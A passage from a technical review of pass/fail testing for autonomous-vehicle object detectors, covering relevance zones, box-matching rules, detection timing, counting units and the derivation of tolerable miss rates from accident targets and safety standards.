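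Hammod's zone follows the planned route more closely. The filter predicts where the car could be along that route in each one-second interval as it speeds up or slows down. It does the same for every other road user over a range of physically possible paths, including illegal ones such as running a red light. An object is relevant if it and the car could be in the same place in the same interval. In 1,567 recordings of about 18 seconds each, the filter kept 11 percent of objects on average, but 30 to 50 percent in a few recordings.

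Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, say a zone should be complete, meaning it contains every safety-critical object, and sound, meaning it contains nothing else. They treat completeness as essential. An incomplete zone lets a system pass after a dangerous miss, while an unsound one only makes the test stricter than necessary. They consider zones built on RSS incomplete when those zones assume that both vehicles will brake in a straight line, because either driver might swerve.

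Their own zone comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory that works backwards from the collision. Topan and colleagues describe any encounter between two vehicles by a state $z$ of five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading, and the two speeds. They start with the set $L$ of states in which the vehicles touch. The computer then finds every earlier state from which a collision is possible before the car has stopped:

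$$S = \{\, z : \text{some controls } u_E, u_C \text{ lead from } z \text{ into } L \text{ within the stopping time} \,\}$$

The controls are the steering and acceleration of the car ($u_E$) and of the other vehicle ($u_C$). Each vehicle may steer towards the other, so an object is outside the zone only if no allowed combination of controls could make them collide. The car brakes at 3.5 m/s² after a response time of 0.5 seconds. The other vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 4.5 m/s², and each can turn its wheels by up to 10 degrees. The calculation covers a grid of 7.2 million states and took 228 seconds. After that, checking an object takes 4.5 milliseconds.

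Topan and colleagues tested their zone on phantom vehicles (false detections) in nuScenes, not on missed vehicles. Of 4,644 phantoms, 35 fell inside the zone. A simpler zone, a circle whose radius is roughly the car's stopping distance, was too large in some places and too small in others. It contained 305 phantoms but left out 13 of the 35, because it ignores how the other vehicle moves. At 50 km/h, the circle's radius is about 40 metres, but an oncoming car at the same speed covers 62 metres in the time the first car needs to stop.

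These counts show how much the choice of zone matters, but not how many dangerous objects the detector missed. Topan and colleagues leave missed detections, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

### What a smaller zone takes for granted

Shrinking the zone usually makes full recall easier to reach, because the remaining objects are fewer and mostly closer. Before filtering, Hammod's system missed about 30 percent of the objects that were not hidden from view. Filtering left developers far fewer misses to fix. It also raised the share of cyclists classified correctly from 81 to 92 percent, and of motorcyclists from 65 to 82 percent. But the share for pedestrians fell from 94 to 92 percent, so the system did slightly worse on the pedestrians who could matter than on pedestrians in general.

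The discarded misses are harmless only if other road users stay within the limits the evaluator set. In the RSS example, lowering the front car's braking limit $b_f$ from 8 to 6 m/s² cuts the safe distance behind the moving car from 14 to 10 metres. A detector that misses cars 12 metres ahead would fail with the first setting and pass with the second, even though the miss is just as dangerous if the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

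Completeness also depends on the assumed limits on speed and braking. Topan and colleagues' zone covers every way two modelled vehicles could collide, but those vehicles never exceed 72 km/h or brake harder than 4.5 m/s². Bansal and colleagues allow braking of up to 7.5 m/s². If a lead car can brake that hard, a zone computed with the lower limit might leave it out. Topan and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the car's own planner responds and brakes as the model assumes.

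Road data could reveal zones that are too small. Hammod checked that the filter kept objects that safety drivers had marked as important, for example because someone had behaved illegally. This is a sensible test, but it covers only behaviour that the drivers encountered. Hammod also argues that most of the misses the filter discarded were harmless, because a vehicle running the same perception software drove on public roads without the safety driver taking over. This is weaker evidence, because a limited trial can easily end before anyone does something rare and dangerous.

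A very large zone would also cause problems. It would fail systems for missing parked cars that could never enter their path, and push developers to work on detecting those cars instead of real hazards. The zone should allow for a wide range of behavior by other road users, such as a driver running a red light, but exclude what is physically impossible, such as a pedestrian moving at 55 km/h.

### Hidden objects

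A child behind a parked van may be the most safety-critical person in the street, yet most pass/fail tests would exclude her. Hammod treats objects with low visibility as irrelevant, so that the system isn't penalised for missing them. The visibility score compares the visible part of an object with its full outline, as seen from the sensors. Topan and colleagues leave out occlusion and expect a separate system to report which space is free.

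A detection test can reasonably exclude a fully hidden child, but partly visible objects are harder to judge. With a high visibility threshold, a system could pass despite missing a cyclist whose head and shoulders show above a parked car, even though a human driver would notice the cyclist. The evaluator should state the threshold because it, like the zone, helps determine which objects the system must detect.

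The car could still hit hidden people whom the gate excludes, so it has to limit its speed where they might step out. One of the five basic rules of RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited. Suppose the van hides everything beyond 15 metres. With the values from the stationary-obstacle example, the car must be going no faster than about 35 km/h to stop for someone who steps out at that distance. A perception test doesn't measure whether the car slows down, so the driving needs its own test.

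### Who decides

The people who build a dataset often decide which objects must never be missed, without setting out to define safety. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, point out that KITTI scores only objects taller than a certain height in the image, while nuScenes applies a different distance limit to each class. nuScenes also labels an object only if a sensor has registered points on it. A detector can reach full recall on such data and still miss objects that these rules excluded, some of which may have been dangerous.

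Mori and colleagues propose to derive the list from traffic law instead. An object is relevant if, in the worst case, it could limit the safe actions open to the car. They work this out for motorways under German law. Because the method doesn't assume a particular planner, a developer can't shrink the list by designing one that ignores certain objects. So far, they have only illustrated the method on recorded motorway traffic.

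Other researchers have asked human drivers which objects matter. Bansal and colleagues reject this method for safety tests because drivers' judgements are only approximate, and Hammod adds that drivers sometimes look at things unrelated to driving.

Whichever method is used, developers and researchers have mostly chosen the numbers so far. A company that sets its own braking limits and visibility threshold can make its gate easier to pass without improving its detector. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked for a supplier, argue that regulators should set the RSS values because these determine what a driver may assume about everyone else on the road. The same argument applies to a full-detection gate. At a minimum, the evaluator should fix and publish the class list, the zone and the visibility threshold before the developer sees the results.

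## Deciding whether an object was detected in time

A detector almost never draws a box exactly around an object, and it often loses a distant object for a few frames. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for how accurate a detection must be, how early it must come and how long it must last. This rule can decide whether a detector passes a full-detection test, because a single missed object fails it.

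Hoss gives the example of a detector that reports only the rear end of a truck. The reported box is much shorter than the truck, so its centre may be more than 2 metres from the true centre and its overlap may be below 0.5. The detection would then count as both a miss and a phantom detection under either matching rule, although the rear end is the part a car behind has to avoid.

### Two boxes around a stopped car

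Suppose a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide has stopped straight ahead, with its rear bumper 8 metres away. One detector reports a box of the right size but 0.7 metres too far away. Another reports the same box 1 metre too close. The overlaps are:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{far}} = \frac{3.3}{4.7} \approx 0.70 \qquad\qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{near}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60$$

KITTI requires an overlap of at least 0.7 for cars, so the far box counts as a hit, while the near box counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

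The far box is the dangerous one for the vehicle. If the planner aims to stop half a metre short of the reported bumper, the far box puts the stopping point 0.2 metres beyond the real bumper, and the vehicle hits the car. With the near box, the vehicle stops 1.5 metres short of the real bumper. The collision happens only if the error lasts until the vehicle stops, and later frames may well correct it.

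### Full coverage

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) propose a rule that reverses both results. Their Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) require the reported box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle. In the camera's view, the reported outline must enclose the true one. Seen from above, the reported box's nearest corner must be no farther from the vehicle than the true box's, and the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must not cross.

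In the camera's view, a box that is too far away can still enclose the object if it is also too large, so checking that view alone is not enough. Comparing nearest corners is also insufficient, because a box turned at an angle can have one corner close to the vehicle and still leave part of the object uncovered.

USC also gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{USC} = \text{IoGT} \times \left(\prod_{i} \frac{d_i^{\,\text{true}}}{\max(d_i^{\,\text{reported}},\, d_i^{\,\text{true}})}\right)^{1/3}$$

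Here IoGT is the share of the true outline that the reported outline covers in the camera's view, and $d_i$ are the distances to the nearest, leftmost and rightmost corners. If the camera is lower than the stopped car's roof, the far box scores about 0.78 and the near box scores 1.

Liao and colleagues tested how well the USC score tracks collisions by running detectors with an AEB function in a simulator. Across detectors, mAP had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, reached 0.81, and the average of NDS and the USC score reached 0.93. This is a good reason to compare detectors by USC, but it doesn't establish what score a detector should need to pass.

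Full coverage is a harsh pass/fail rule because a box that leaves one centimetre of bumper exposed fails. Developers can also satisfy it easily by enlarging every box. USC limits how much they can enlarge the boxes because it applies only to boxes that another matching rule has already paired with an object.

### Weighting the near side

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, keep the overlap ratio but give more weight to the parts of the object nearest the vehicle. Each point of the true box gets the weight

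$$\omega = \left(\frac{\text{distance to the box's centre}}{\text{distance to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

and ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) is

$$\text{EC-IoU} = \frac{W(P \cap G)}{W(G) + A(P) - A(P \cap G)}$$

where $P$ is the reported box, $G$ the true one, $A$ ordinary area and $W$ weighted area. With $\alpha = 4$, the stopped car's rear bumper counts about five times as much as its front. The far box then scores 0.60 and the near box 0.72. Enlarging a box still lowers its score, because the extra area remains in the denominator.

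Liao and colleagues scored two lidar and two camera detectors on nuScenes. EC-IoU was close to ordinary overlap for cars, but much lower for trucks with all four detectors. For PGD, one of the camera detectors, the truck score was 0.71 by ordinary overlap and 0.53 by EC-IoU. They suggest that large vehicles are hard to cover fully from the self-driving vehicle's angle. A detector could therefore have an acceptable average overlap for trucks while placing their rear ends too far away.

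### Matching by clearance

A planner that keeps a fixed margin around obstacles can tolerate errors smaller than that margin. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving software company TIER IV, rejects a match if the detector places an object's near surface more than 0.5 metres too far away. If the detector places the surface too close, the box can still match as long as its corners are near enough to the true ones.

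In a test of this idea, a planner received true object positions with errors added. When every object within 20 metres was moved by 0.6 metres, mAP was almost the same whether the objects were placed too near (83.2) or too far (83.3). The score based on clearance was 76.6 for the near error and 24.7 for the far one. The planner's driving score rose slightly from 0.928 with no errors to 0.935 with the near error, and fell to 0.858 with the far one.

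For objects beyond 20 metres, the same far error cut the clearance score to 25.0 but barely changed the driving score (0.925). A fixed half-metre margin therefore seems too strict for distant objects, which the vehicle has time to locate again. A pass/fail test could allow a larger error at long range and tighten the limit as the object gets closer.

The two boxes around the stopped car fare as follows:

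| Matching rule | Far box (0.7 m too far) | Near box (1 m too close) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 0.7 | Hit | Miss |
| Centres within 2 m | Hit | Hit |
| Full coverage (USC) | Miss | Hit |
| EC-IoU of at least 0.7, $\alpha = 4$ | Miss | Hit |
| Near surface at most 0.5 m too far | Miss | Hit |

### What changes when detectors are ranked and trained this way

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, by the same four researchers as USC and EC-IoU, applies both measures to newer systems. On nuScenes it compares nine detectors that use cameras, lidar or both. Ordinary measures of position and overlap penalise the camera detectors heavily. USC penalises them less because it tolerates boxes that are too large or too close. PGD does well on ordinary measures but less well on USC, as does BEVFusion, which can combine cameras with lidar. Tanaka and colleagues found a similar reversal with their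 clearance score, on which BEVFusion scored below the older CenterPoint (26.0 to 36.9) despite its higher mAP (68.4 to 56.3).

The researchers then trained two camera detectors, PGD and PETR, for six more rounds, with either the original objective or one based on EC-IoU. The EC-IoU objective moved boxes towards the vehicle. With $\alpha = 4$, the combined NDS and USC score rose from 64.2 to 65.4 for PGD and from 64.1 to 64.8 for PETR, and mAP did not fall. These gains are small, and each is an average of only three runs.

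The study also tests cooperative perception, in which a vehicle adds data from roadside sensors to its own. It uses recordings from an intersection in Garching, Germany. The benchmark's own rule scores objects from a roadside camera's view and accepts an overlap of just 0.1. The researchers scored only objects visible from the vehicle, required overlaps of 0.3 to 0.7 depending on class, and then repeated the scoring with EC-IoU:

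| Sensors | mAP, ordinary overlap | mAP, EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lidar | 57.0 | 55.1 |
| Vehicle and roadside lidar | 67.5 | 55.8 |
| Vehicle cameras and lidar | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Vehicle and roadside cameras and lidar | 71.1 | 68.4 |

In the lidar-only setup, adding roadside data raised the score by 10.5 points under ordinary overlap but by only 0.7 under EC-IoU. The cooperative system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the vehicle, an error the researchers call "box-pulling". A pass/fail test with a loose matching rule would have counted almost all of the 10.5-point improvement.

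From these scores the study estimates that roadside sensors could cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. This estimate deserves little weight. The starting figure assumes that automated vehicles have already halved collisions. The reduction comes from multiplying the gain of 7.5 points by an assumed correlation and a ratio of two spreads:

$$0.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{5.48}}{5} \times 7.5 \approx 2.81$$

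The square root represents the chance variation in a year's collision count, which is unrelated to how much safer one detector is than another. For starting figures below 1.44, the formula predicts a negative number of collisions. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are strong.

The result for end-to-end driving is more convincing. The SparseDrive model learns detection, prediction and planning together. Adding EC-IoU to its training cut the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, averaged over ten training runs. Its ordinary detection score, NDS, also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. But the test compares planned paths with recorded traffic, so no other road user reacts to the car.

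### Distance, delay and gaps

Even a perfectly placed bounding box is useless if it comes too late. One possible deadline is the moment the object comes within the RSS safe distance, for example 26 metres at 50 km/h.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measure how far away a system can reliably detect an object. They multiply a detection's overlap by its confidence to get a quality score $y$, and estimate its mean and spread at each distance $x$. The perception characteristics distance is

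$$\text{PCD} = \max\{\,x : P(y > y_{\min}) > p_{\min}\,\}$$

or the farthest distance at which the quality is good enough with sufficient probability. They tested it on images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian, taken at 4 to 250 metres on a track in Virginia, in clear weather and in artificial rain. The distance was much shorter in rain than in clear daylight for a car detector that they show as an example.

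A pass/fail test would need a stricter formula, because this one takes the farthest distance that qualifies, even if the detector is unreliable somewhere closer. The example also uses a $p_{\min}$ of 0.5, so the detector may miss the object almost half the time at that distance. Flickering is a problem at motorway speeds. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, a detector's confidence in a car ahead fluctuated beyond about 70 metres, dropping as low as 0.24.

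A system that detects an object early may still lose it later. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road trial in which a car approached a stop sign at 10 mph while a person partly blocked the view. The system detected the sign with high confidence at first but then failed to do so consistently. A rule based only on the distance at first detection would have counted this as a success.

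The car also keeps moving while its computer processes each frame. Tanaka and colleagues therefore compare each detection with where the object is when the computer finishes, instead of where it was when the sensor recorded it. BEVFormer, a camera detector, took 416 milliseconds per frame on their hardware, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres. Its mAP fell from 41.7 to 18.3 when they counted the delay. Combining nine lidar scans instead of three raised CenterPoint's mAP from 52.5 to 56.3, but lowered the score that includes delay from 50.3 to 43.7. These results depend on the computer as well as the software, so a pass/fail test should use the hardware that the vehicle will carry.

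The rule must also limit how long a gap in detection may last after the deadline. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) describes the mildest case, in which detection fails in one frame but succeeds in the frames around it. Hoss suggests that an evaluator may ignore such a miss if the frame rate is high enough. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) is stricter and treats every miss in its region of interest as hazardous, even though it uses Salay and colleagues' stopped-car case, in which a crash requires at least 14 consecutive misses.

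The limit on consecutive misses is better set in seconds than in frames, because the duration of a frame depends on the frame rate. Nine misses in a row last 0.9 seconds at ten frames a second, long enough for a car at 40 km/h to travel 10 metres. At twenty frames a second they last 0.45 seconds.

### The wrong label

Suppose the system labels a cyclist as a pedestrian and the vehicle brakes in time. The nuScenes tracking evaluation matches only objects of the same class, so it records a missed cyclist and a false detection of a pedestrian. Hoss (2023) notes in an earlier version of the checklist, *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, that an evaluator could instead count the cyclist as detected but misclassified.

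Successful braking is weak evidence that the label did not matter. The vehicle may have braked because the cyclist was already in its path. If the cyclist had approached from the side, software that expected walking speed could have predicted the crossing too late. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its label for the person crossing and predicted the crossing too late.

A reasonable compromise is to count an object as detected if the system reports its position and speed accurately enough, whatever label it assigns, and to test labels separately. Speed matters because, as Hoss points out, getting the speed of a correctly matched object wrong can still be unsafe.

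### Frames, tracks and encounters

The evaluator must also decide whether to count frames, tracks or encounters. Counting by frame scores every object as a hit or miss in each image or scan. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a track, the system's continuous record of one object, can continue through missed frames. The track breaks if the system mistakes the object for a new one, an error called an identity switch. Counting by encounter gives each object a single result for the whole time it matters.

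A recording might show five pedestrians, each in the critical zone for 20 frames. A track counts as a success if it is unbroken and covers at least 80 percent of a pedestrian's frames in the zone. An encounter counts as a success if the system detects the pedestrian by the eighth frame and then never loses them for more than three frames in a row.

| Pedestrian | What happened | Frames detected | Track | Encounter |
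|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected throughout | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Missed in two separate frames | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | First detected in frame 11 | 10 | No | No |
| 4 | Missed in frame 10, then tracked as a new person | 19 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Never detected | 0 | No | No |
| Recall | | 67% | 40% | 60% |

If the recording contained only pedestrians 1, 2 and 4, recall would be 95 percent by frame, 67 percent by track and 100 percent by encounter. The same output would pass a test that counts encounters but fail one that counts frames or tracks.

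Published figures also differ in this way. The largest detector in *RAMS* missed 41 percent of the pedestrians and cyclists, but its "frame miss rate" was 19.5 percent. A reader who saw only the second figure could easily think the detector missed about half as many people as it did.

A pass/fail test usually works better when it counts encounters rather than frames, but frame counts are worth keeping because they show developers how close a system came to losing an object.

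### The choices a gate must state

Hoss's checklist covers the choices that go into an evaluator's "test oracle", the procedure that identifies hits, misses and phantom detections. For a full-detection gate, the evaluator should state at least:

- how people or software produced the ground truth, which sensors they used, how far it reaches and how accurate it is;
- which areas and partly hidden objects count, and what happens if a real pedestrian stands just inside the critical zone but the system reports them just outside it;
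- the matching measure and its limit, including how much error in distance, speed and class is acceptable;
- whether one reported box may match two cyclists riding together, or two boxes one pedestrian;
- the confidence threshold;
- how the evaluator aligns the clocks of the system and the ground truth, and whether a detection counts from the sensor reading or from the moment the planner receives it;
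- the unit of counting, the deadline for first detection and the longest permitted gap.

Some existing evaluations already record data that would help decide whether an object was detected in time. The nuScenes tracking evaluation, for example, reports how many seconds a system takes to start tracking an object and how long the longest gap in tracking lasts. It uses these measurements to describe performance, but a pass/fail test could set limits on both.

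Even a complete checklist leaves room for judgement. Hoss concludes that nobody can define hits and misses fully objectively, partly because people have to decide how to label the ground truth. Annotators for nuScenes, for example, are instructed to use their "best judgment" on some boxes. Many of the other choices are easy to write down, but researchers often leave them out. Hoss had co-written an earlier study, and applying the checklist to it revealed several choices that had never been published, including how the study handled hidden objects and whether several tracks could match one real vehicle.

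## Turning an accident target into a permitted miss rate

No developer can promise that a car will never miss a critical object on the road, so the car's safety depends on how rare such misses are. To set a limit on the miss rate, engineers can choose a tolerable number of accidents per hour and divide it by the estimated number of critical decisions the system makes in an hour.

### From deaths per hour to misses per decision

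Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of slides for a project of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), does this for a car that should be no deadlier than a human driver. Lala takes the US figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or one death in about 1.8 million hours. A typical critical decision is whether the thing ahead is a plastic bag or a person. Lala assumes 10 such decisions an hour on a highway in daylight, and 100 an hour in city traffic, at night or in snow. For the harder conditions, the permitted miss rate is

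$$m = \frac{5.5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ deaths per hour}}{100 \text{ decisions per hour}} = 5.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

or one miss in about 182 million decisions. In easy conditions it is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Lala notes that a miss rate of 0.01 to 0.1 percent counts as excellent for most machine-learning algorithms. That is 18,000 to 180,000 times the stricter limit.

The division leaves out two quantities that Lala sets to 1. With them, it becomes

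$$m = \frac{s\,F}{D\,k}$$

where $F$ is the tolerable number of deaths per hour, $s$ the share of them allotted to perception, $D$ the number of critical decisions per hour, and $k$ the probability that a miss kills someone.

Lala discusses two of these inputs, and both could make the limit stricter. If perception failures cause only half of all deaths, the limit halves. Lala also suspects that critical decisions really come every few seconds. At one decision every three seconds, $D$ is 1,200, and the limit falls to 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

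The value of $k$, in contrast, can raise the limit, because not every miss causes a death. A missed pedestrian may step back, the car may detect her a moment later, and many collisions are not fatal. If one miss in a thousand killed someone, the limit would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The most lenient of these choices gives a limit about 24,000 times higher than the strictest.

Using the same death rate for both kinds of road is also a problem, because 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ is an average over all driving. If human drivers kill more people per hour on a snowy night than on a clear highway, matching them would permit a higher miss rate in the snow than Lala allows, and a lower one on the highway.

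The calculation is therefore a poor source for an exact threshold, but it shows that a driverless car needs a very low miss rate per decision. If 10,000 cars each drove ten hours a day and exactly met Lala's limit, they would still kill someone about every 18 days under Lala's assumptions.

### SMIRK: six requirements with borrowed figures

The pedestrian-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has a miss-rate limit of 7 percent, roughly 13 million times Lala's limit. The two limits are hard to compare because SMIRK assists a driver who can still brake, and its limit applies to single images.

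SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to keep the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

The safety case sets six performance requirements. Four of them concern hits, misses and phantom detections:

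| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Phantom detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two require SMIRK to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and to process at least ten images a second. It met both easily: its largest error was 12.8 centimetres and its longest processing time was 52 milliseconds.

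None of the limits comes from an accident target. The team adapted its requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). It took the 93 percent figure from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety cases for machine learning, and modelled its limits for misses and phantom detections on another earlier study.

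A hazard analysis explains why the phantom limit is tighter than the miss limit. Like Cheng, the team reasoned that a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for needless braking, which can also kill. Lala counts needless braking only as a rough ride. The hazard analysis doesn't explain why the miss limit is 7 percent rather than 2 or 10.

The results in the table come from simulated images of three pedestrian figures that the team had kept out of the training data. Engineers who had not built the detector ran the test. Without the filter, the detector produced too many phantom detections. The filter solved that but raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 percent, which was still below the limit.

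SMIRK did not meet every requirement as written, although the paper concludes that it did. The detector alone failed the phantom limit. With the filter, it failed the limit on five-image sequences, scoring 2.3 percent when the written limit was 1 percent. The team tested against 3 percent instead.

The filter's mistakes were also mostly on one figure, the male construction worker. He accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses it added over all distances, as missed images of him rose from 54 to 2,600. The filter is designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it, whatever later images contain. If it rejects a pedestrian early, the braking system could therefore receive no detection of that person for the rest of the encounter, which is far more dangerous than the same number of scattered misses.

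The team then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible image every time, so it had full recall by encounter, but the car still hit two pedestrians. One started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which barely slowed before impact. The other started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h. Both runs counted as passes because the criterion was whether the car started emergency braking.

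### A detector target for an aircraft brake

Aviation requirements for detectors have sometimes used benchmark scores too. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, requires a network that reads airport signs to have an average precision above 95 percent. That figure doesn't determine how many signs the network will miss.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of KBR and NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a miss rate from a safety target instead. Its example is a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are also looking for signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a failed warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows minor failures at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system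 and adjust it for an average of two signs per flight. The detector may then fail to confirm a sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

The next step is to calculate how many images the detector gets. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, which takes 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system collects 12 images in that time and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them.

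Pai requires at least six hits, so seven or more misses cause a failure. If the detector misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The probability of failure reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement for $p$ slightly lower, at 0.1, which reduces the probability of failure to 5 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that misses a sign in one image in ten would therefore miss only one sign in 20,000 altogether.

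For the same system, the earlier *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image and required only five hits. Pai considers the justification for these values weak, partly because they rest on a Poisson distribution, which is less precise here than the binomial formula above. The binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for these values, twice Pai's target. To meet the target with five hits, the detector could miss at most about 17 percent of images.

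### When the misses come together

These results depend heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, which was also the weak point in the stopped-car calculation by Salay and colleagues. Suppose a detector misses 19 percent of images overall and needs five hits to confirm an object. The share of encounters that fail depends on how the misses are distributed:

| Distribution of the misses | Fails with 12 images | Fails with 10 images |
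|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04% | 0.49% |
| 1% of objects missed in every image, other misses independent | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| All misses on objects that the detector never finds | 19% | 19% |
| Just enough misses in each failed encounter to make it fail | 28.5% | 31.7% |

All four detectors have the same per-frame recall. In the second row, only about one miss in nineteen comes from an object the detector never finds, but with 12 images this makes failures about 26 times as common as in the first row. The share of encounters that fail can't be lower than the share of objects the detector never finds, however well it detects the rest. To meet Pai's target, the share of objects never found has to stay below one in 5,000.

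The last row is the worst possible case. With Pai's rule of six hits in 12 images, it follows from

$$P(\text{fail}) \leq \frac{12\,p}{7}$$

because each failed encounter uses up at least seven misses. A detector that misses 10 percent of images could therefore fail to confirm up to 17 percent of signs. To guarantee the target without assuming independence, it could miss only about 0.012 percent of images, a limit more than 800 times stricter than Pai's.

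Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and says that engineers may use the model to set requirements but not to verify them. Pai argues that any detector that meets the requirements will meet the safety target. That is true if engineers check the target itself, which is one of the requirements, but not if they check only the miss rate per image.

Misses clustered strongly in the SMIRK results. With the filter, the system missed about 2 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4 percent of five-image sequences would have contained more than one. The actual figure was 2.3 percent, about six times as high. For the detector alone, the figure was about 70 times what independence would predict, although the numbers were much smaller. The images were simulated and had little variety, so the ratios may differ on real roads, but some clustering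 is to be expected.

*Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) adds that lasting failures are worrying because something else in the system may go wrong in the meantime.

Assuming that images are independent can also make Lala's target look easy. If each critical decision drew on 12 independent images and needed the object to be detected in at least six, a detector could miss 2.6 percent of images and still meet the limit of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. This doesn't show that the detector is as safe as a human driver, since it would fail the target if it consistently missed one pedestrian in a million, for example because of unusual clothing. Combining several sensors could help, but only if they don't miss the same objects.

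### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a working detector missing a pedestrian. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that developers must define a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, and validation targets, the results that would show they have met it. They can then divide the criteria and targets among parts of the system such as perception. The standard doesn't prescribe a miss rate.

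In Burton's version of such a criterion, the detector must behave acceptably on a large enough share of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs on the road:

$$\frac{\text{probability of inputs within the assumptions that the detector handles acceptably}}{\text{probability of all inputs within the assumptions}} \geq AC$$

The assumptions describe where and how the system operates, and $AC$ is the acceptance criterion. Nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, so a failure rate measured in tests is an approximation. For example, if the test data contain too few construction workers, the measured failure rate will be too low for a detector that tends to miss them.

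Burton wants developers to settle many of the details on Hoss's checklist, and adds that they can require errors to be spread evenly across kinds of input. SMIRK's average of 3.2 percent hides the concentration of its misses on one figure, which such a requirement might have exposed.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It asks developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that their data are suitable, test the component and monitor it in use. They then have to combine the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document doesn't set a general miss rate.

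An older standard, ISO 26262, does contain numerical targets, which may be why people expect one for perception. According to NVIDIA (2021), it limits dangerous hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour at its highest safety level. But this limit covers random faults, such as a failed memory cell. A network that misses a cyclist because its training data included too few similar cyclists has no such fault, and it will probably miss the next similar cyclist too.

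The lack of a common figure is reasonable because a tolerable miss rate depends on whether a driver is watching, how fast the car is going and how many frames it has to detect an object. But without a common figure, a company can follow the process in both standards and still choose a lenient limit. An assessor should therefore ask how the company derived its limit, as well as what the limit is.

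### Full recall by frame and by encounter

None of these derivations supports requiring full recall in every frame. A detector that missed 10 percent of images, each independently of the others, as Pai allows, would confirm 99.995 percent of signs. But it would miss at least one image of 72 percent of signs, and so fail an every-frame test on them. To pass that test as reliably as Pai's target requires, it could miss only about one image in 60,000.

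Full recall per encounter makes more sense, and the accident target helps decide when to require it. If a driverless car may miss only one critical object in 182 million, a system that meets this limit would almost never miss one in a representative test of 10,000 encounters. A single miss is then strong evidence that the system does not meet the limit, which justifies failing it.

Requiring full detection would be unfair if the target were looser. A sign detector that exactly met Pai's limit of one failure in 5,000 would have an 18 percent chance of missing at least one sign in a test of 1,000. Here the evaluator should set a small number of allowed misses in advance and investigate each miss to check whether the detector always misses that kind of object. The same applies if the test consists of unusually hard encounters, because even a system that is safe enough on the road may miss some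 of those.

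## What a test with no misses proves

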